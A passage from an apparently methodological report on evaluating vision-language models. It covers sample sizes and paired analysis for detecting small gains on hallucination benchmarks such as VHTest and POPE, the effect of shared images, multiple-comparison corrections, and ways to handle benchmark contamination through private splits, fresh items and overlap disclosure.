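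$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.489}{0.031^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to 80% power. With VHTest's 240 held-out items, an unpaired comparison would detect this gain only about one time in ten. It could reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, his formula halves the variance, so 2,000 questions suffice. (His worked example gives a reduction of one third, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.) For right-or-wrong answers, the requirement depends on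 $D$, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big(D - 0.031^2\big)}{0.031^2}$$

| Share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 810 |
| 20% | 1,630 |
| 30% | 2,440 |
| 49% (unrelated answers) | 4,000 |

A light fine-tuning run probably leaves most answers unchanged, so it would fall near the top of this table. The researcher can estimate $D$ from a small pilot before committing to thousands of questions.

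The required number of questions rises again when several questions share an image, because one blurry photograph can spoil several answers. If each image has $m$ questions and the results within an image have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. One version of POPE has 3,000 questions but only 500 images, so a correlation of 0.1 would make it as informative as 2,000 independent questions. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

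Miller also suggests recording the probability that the model gives to the right answer instead of sampling one answer, which removes sampling noise. For yes/no questions, those probabilities can also be used to compute the area under the ROC curve. He advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to reduce this noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

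Running many tests also raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck. With eight independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem. Here it could be the difference in sensitivity between the main and control arms on the second benchmark.

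### Retiring or renewing a benchmark

A benchmark score is useful because the benchmark's questions represent a much larger set of possible questions. Training on the benchmark's questions adjusts the model's weights to suit them, so success on them no longer predicts success on the rest.

Holding out some benchmark items for testing only partly fixes the problems caused by training on the rest. The held-out items show how well the model answers new questions built the same way. Readers care about such questions because models that fail them also tend to fail elsewhere, but researchers observed that tendency in models without this training, and it may not hold for a model that has had it. The benchmark can still measure other models, though a ranking that mixes trained and untrained ones is hard to interpret.

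Often nobody outside the developer knows which kind a model is. Zhongye Liu and colleagues compared seven models, and LLaVA-OneVision had the highest symmetric accuracy on POPE, 0.843. They suggest that it was trained on simple questions about whether an object is present, and that its training data may overlap with POPE. On VHTest, its symmetric accuracy was 0.328, below GPT-4o's 0.423.

One remedy is a private split, in which the benchmark's owners keep some questions secret and score the answers themselves. This prevents direct training on those questions, but someone has to run the scoring service for years, and commercial developers still see the questions when their models answer them. Repeated scoring also leaks information. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best of them will score about 82.4% on 1,000 private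 questions by luck. Limiting submissions reduces this problem. Secrecy also makes wrong labels harder to find. Neuhaus and Hein could correct POPE only because its images and answers were public.

Freshly generated items avoid these problems but take more resources to produce. They also make scores from different years hard to compare, because new items may be easier or harder. When Huang and colleagues made 30 counting items with each of several image generators, three models averaged 14% on the images from DALL-E 3 and 26% on those from Stable Diffusion XL. Each new edition therefore needs to be run on a few old, unchanged models for comparison. If the items are generated the same way each year, training on last year's edition still prepares a model for this year's.

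The easiest remedy is for developers to disclose which benchmarks contributed to training and publish a search for overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI agents, compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Searching for similar meaning is important because paraphrased test items can get past a search for matching text, according to work that *BAITBENCH* cites. For multimodal models, the search would have to cover images as well. Disclosure depends on the developer's honesty, and it can give readers a reason to disregard a score without giving them a better one.

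A benchmark's owners could publish one part for training and keep a smaller part private. When scores on the private part start rising faster than scores on other tests, they could replace it and release the old questions so that others can check the labels. A private part of 1,630 questions would be enough to detect a three-point gain if the models being compared differ on a fifth of them. At VHTest's rate, writing that many questions would take about 400 hours each time.
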